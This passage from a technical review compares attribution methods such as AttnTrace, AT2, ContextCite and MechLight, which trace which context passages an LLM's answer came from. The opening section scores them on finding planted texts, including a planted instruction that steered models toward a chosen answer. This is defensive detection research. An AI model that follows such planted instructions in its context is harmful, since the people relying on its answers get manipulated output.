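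| Attributor | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Model's own citations | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
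| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Picking at random would give about 0.03 to 0.06 in the first three columns and 0.10 in the others, so the gradient is near chance in nearly every column. Leave-one-out is the worst or second-worst method in every column because removing one planted text leaves four others that give the same answer. The test's design also favors the method in the eighth row, which measures how likely the response is when the prompt contains only one text, because each planted text was enough by itself. That method can be much less effective when the answer depends on two texts together.

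AT2 beat average attention by 0.10 to 0.14 on the long documents and lost to it by 0.09 to 0.24 on the retrieved passages. The researchers suggest that the important heads differ between tasks, and that attention spreads over the planted texts. The spreading affects average attention too, so it can't explain the reversal. The differences between tasks might explain it. Source length might too, since AT2 sums the weights within a source and the baseline here averages them. The chunks were all 100 words long, but retrieved passages can vary in length.

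### AttnTrace's two changes to attention

AttnTrace also uses average attention, but it scores a text by the mean weight of its five most-attended tokens instead of all its tokens. The researchers observed that attention within a text concentrates on a few tokens, often punctuation such as periods, and they suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information from the sentence. If so, a high weight on a period can carry information about the sentence's content.

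Second, it addresses the spreading of attention by rereading the response with random parts of the context:

score of text *t* = (1/30) × Σ over 30 random subsets that contain *t* of [mean weight of its top five tokens]

Each subset keeps 40 percent of the texts. This could help because identical tokens split a head's attention, so *m* of them can get at most 1/*m* each. Suppose a head gives 80 percent of its attention to five identical tokens, one from each planted passage, so that each gets 16 percent. A subset contains two of the five on average. If the weight on all other tokens, before normalization, shrinks in the same proportion, the two still share 80 percent of the attention and each gets 40 percent.

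In this head, though, attention to the irrelevant passages left in the subset also grows by a factor of 2.5, so the ranking stays the same and the improvement must come from somewhere else. Other heads may attend mostly to the question, which every subset keeps. Removing passages would then hardly change the weights in those heads, so the heads that attend to the planted text would count for more in the average.

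AttnTrace is therefore partly an ablation method, but it measures attention weights on the reduced prompts instead of probabilities. On Natural Questions it took 8.5 seconds per response, compared with 0.8 for average attention and 179.5 for ContextCite. Its advantage over plain attention was largest on NarrativeQA, where it scored 0.96 and plain attention scored 0.72.

The test counts all five planted texts as correct, so it can't show which of them the model used. The researchers know that the five together caused the answer because they compared responses with and without the planted text, which is itself an ablation of a group. They also tested removing the five chunks that AttnTrace scored highest. With three copies planted in MuSiQue documents, this reduced how often the model gave the planted answer from 77 percent to 1 percent.

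High scores on planted text are also weak evidence of how any one model computes its answer. Closed models such as GPT-5 don't expose their attention weights, so the researchers ran AttnTrace on Llama-3.1-8B as it read those models' answers. AttnTrace still found 87 to 92 percent of the planted chunks in MuSiQue documents, compared with 93 percent for Llama's own answers. The planted instruction contained the answer word for word, so an attribution method could find it by matching text. A test with decoys that contained the same words but had no effect would be harder, and the table doesn't include one.

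### Answers that reveal their source

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, put competing answers in the prompt so that they can tell from the response which source the model used. In one example, the model has learned that the football club Newport County is headquartered in Newport, but one passage places the headquarters in Ankara and another in Calgary. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the first passage.

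They built four cases, keeping only questions where the answer in the passage differed from the one the model gave from memory:

- one passage that contradicts the model's memory
- one irrelevant passage that contains a wrong answer
- two passages that contradict the model's memory and each other
- one irrelevant and one contradicting passage

They tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and scored individual tokens. The ablation method replaced one token at a time with a padding token and measured how much the answer's raw score fell. The attention method used a single head from the last layer, so its results don't apply directly to averages over all heads.

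Sun and colleagues also propose MechLight, which searches all layers for the head whose output most raises the score of the model's answer relative to the competing answer, then uses that head's attention weights. In effect, it is AT2 with a coefficient of 1 on a single head, chosen separately for each response.

For the first case, the table shows how much information the five highest scores in the passage give about whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. At 100 percent, the scores would be enough to tell which source the model used. The last column gives the reciprocal rank of the answer token (1 if it ranked first, 0.5 if second), which measures how well the method located the answer within the passage. In that column, the entry for attention is a mean and the others are medians.

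| Attributor | Uncertainty about passage or memory removed | Reciprocal rank of the answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Token ablation | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Last-layer attention | about 9% | 0.147 |

The ranking depends on what the methods are used to find. Ablation best showed whether the model used the passage, though its results varied widely between models and datasets. Integrated gradients showed little about that but located the answer token nearly as well as MechLight. With two passages, MechLight did best at identifying which one the model had used, but its scores removed only 24.9 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 17.9 percent for ablation.

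MechLight has an advantage over the other methods. In every case, the passage and the model's memory give different answers, so the response reveals which source the model used. MechLight chooses its attention head by comparing those two answers. When the model answers from memory, MechLight picks a head that promotes the memory answer, and such a head may attend little to the passage. MechLight could not make this comparison if the two answers agreed.

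All four methods got worse as the passages got longer, and with two long passages they were biased by position. Ablation and integrated gradients tended to score the second passage higher, while the two attention-based methods tended to score the first higher. The biases persisted when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages. The models may depend more on one position, but because the two pairs of methods favor opposite positions on the same models, at least one pair must introduce some bias.

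Sun and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions about whether deletion tests rank the methods in the same order as their own tests. They are surprised that integrated gradients and attention did so badly, since both score high on deletion tests. But they later say that the better results of ablation and MechLight support a link between deletion tests and theirs.

### Claims from memory and claims from passages

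Abbas and colleagues also identified the source from the answer, but in ordinary retrieval prompts. In the test described earlier, they replaced a value such as a date throughout the passages, then labeled the source "context" if the model gave the new value and "memory" if it repeated the original. They discarded the 19 to 24 percent of cases where the answer didn't show which source the model used.

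Their first version changed the passages but not their titles, so a passage whose text now said 2029 was still titled "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims attributed to memory from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. Three annotators then judged 120 cases from the 14-billion-parameter model without seeing the labels, and their majority agreed with the labels 83 percent of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were cases labeled "context" that the annotators attributed to memory. In most, the answer gave the false value while objecting to it, which the rule correctly counts as reading the passage.

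They then tested how well each signal separates the two kinds of claim. They used AUROC, the probability that, by that signal, a randomly chosen claim from memory looks more like memory than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Chance is 0.5, and the figures below are averages over six models.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in uncertainty at the value's token when all passages are removed | 0.79 |
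| The same comparison over the whole sentence (ConSens, an existing method) | 0.70 |
| Probability hold (only the cited passages kept) | 0.67 |
| Largest leave-one-out effect of any passage | 0.61 |
| Probability drop (cited passages removed) | 0.59 |

ContextCite scored 0.507, no better than chance, although it found planted text well in the earlier test. Abbas and colleagues ran it only on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 ablations per claim. The planted-text test measures how well a method finds the text behind an answer that came from the context. This test measures whether a method can detect that the answer came from the context at all, and scores that rank passages aren't designed for that. Abbas and colleagues make the same point about the methods in their comparison.

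The best signal also removes text, so the table doesn't show that removing text is the wrong approach. It removes all the passages at once, so no redundant copy of the date remains in the prompt. It measures the effect only at the token that carries the date, so the other dozen or so tokens in the sentence don't dilute the signal.

But the experimenters knew which token to measure. When they scored every number in the answer and took the largest change, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The estimates are also rough because few claims came from memory (35 for that model). The experimenters didn't run methods that read attention or hidden states, such as MIRAGE, a 2024 method for attributing answers to documents, so these labels don't provide a ranking for attention.

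A larger problem is that the token signal mostly detects what the model knows. Qwen2.5-7B could give the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of those. The signal's AUROC was 0.65 on these 220 claims, compared with 0.81 on the claims where the model didn't know the value. The signal is less reliable when the model could have answered without the passage, which is also when a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the passage mattered.
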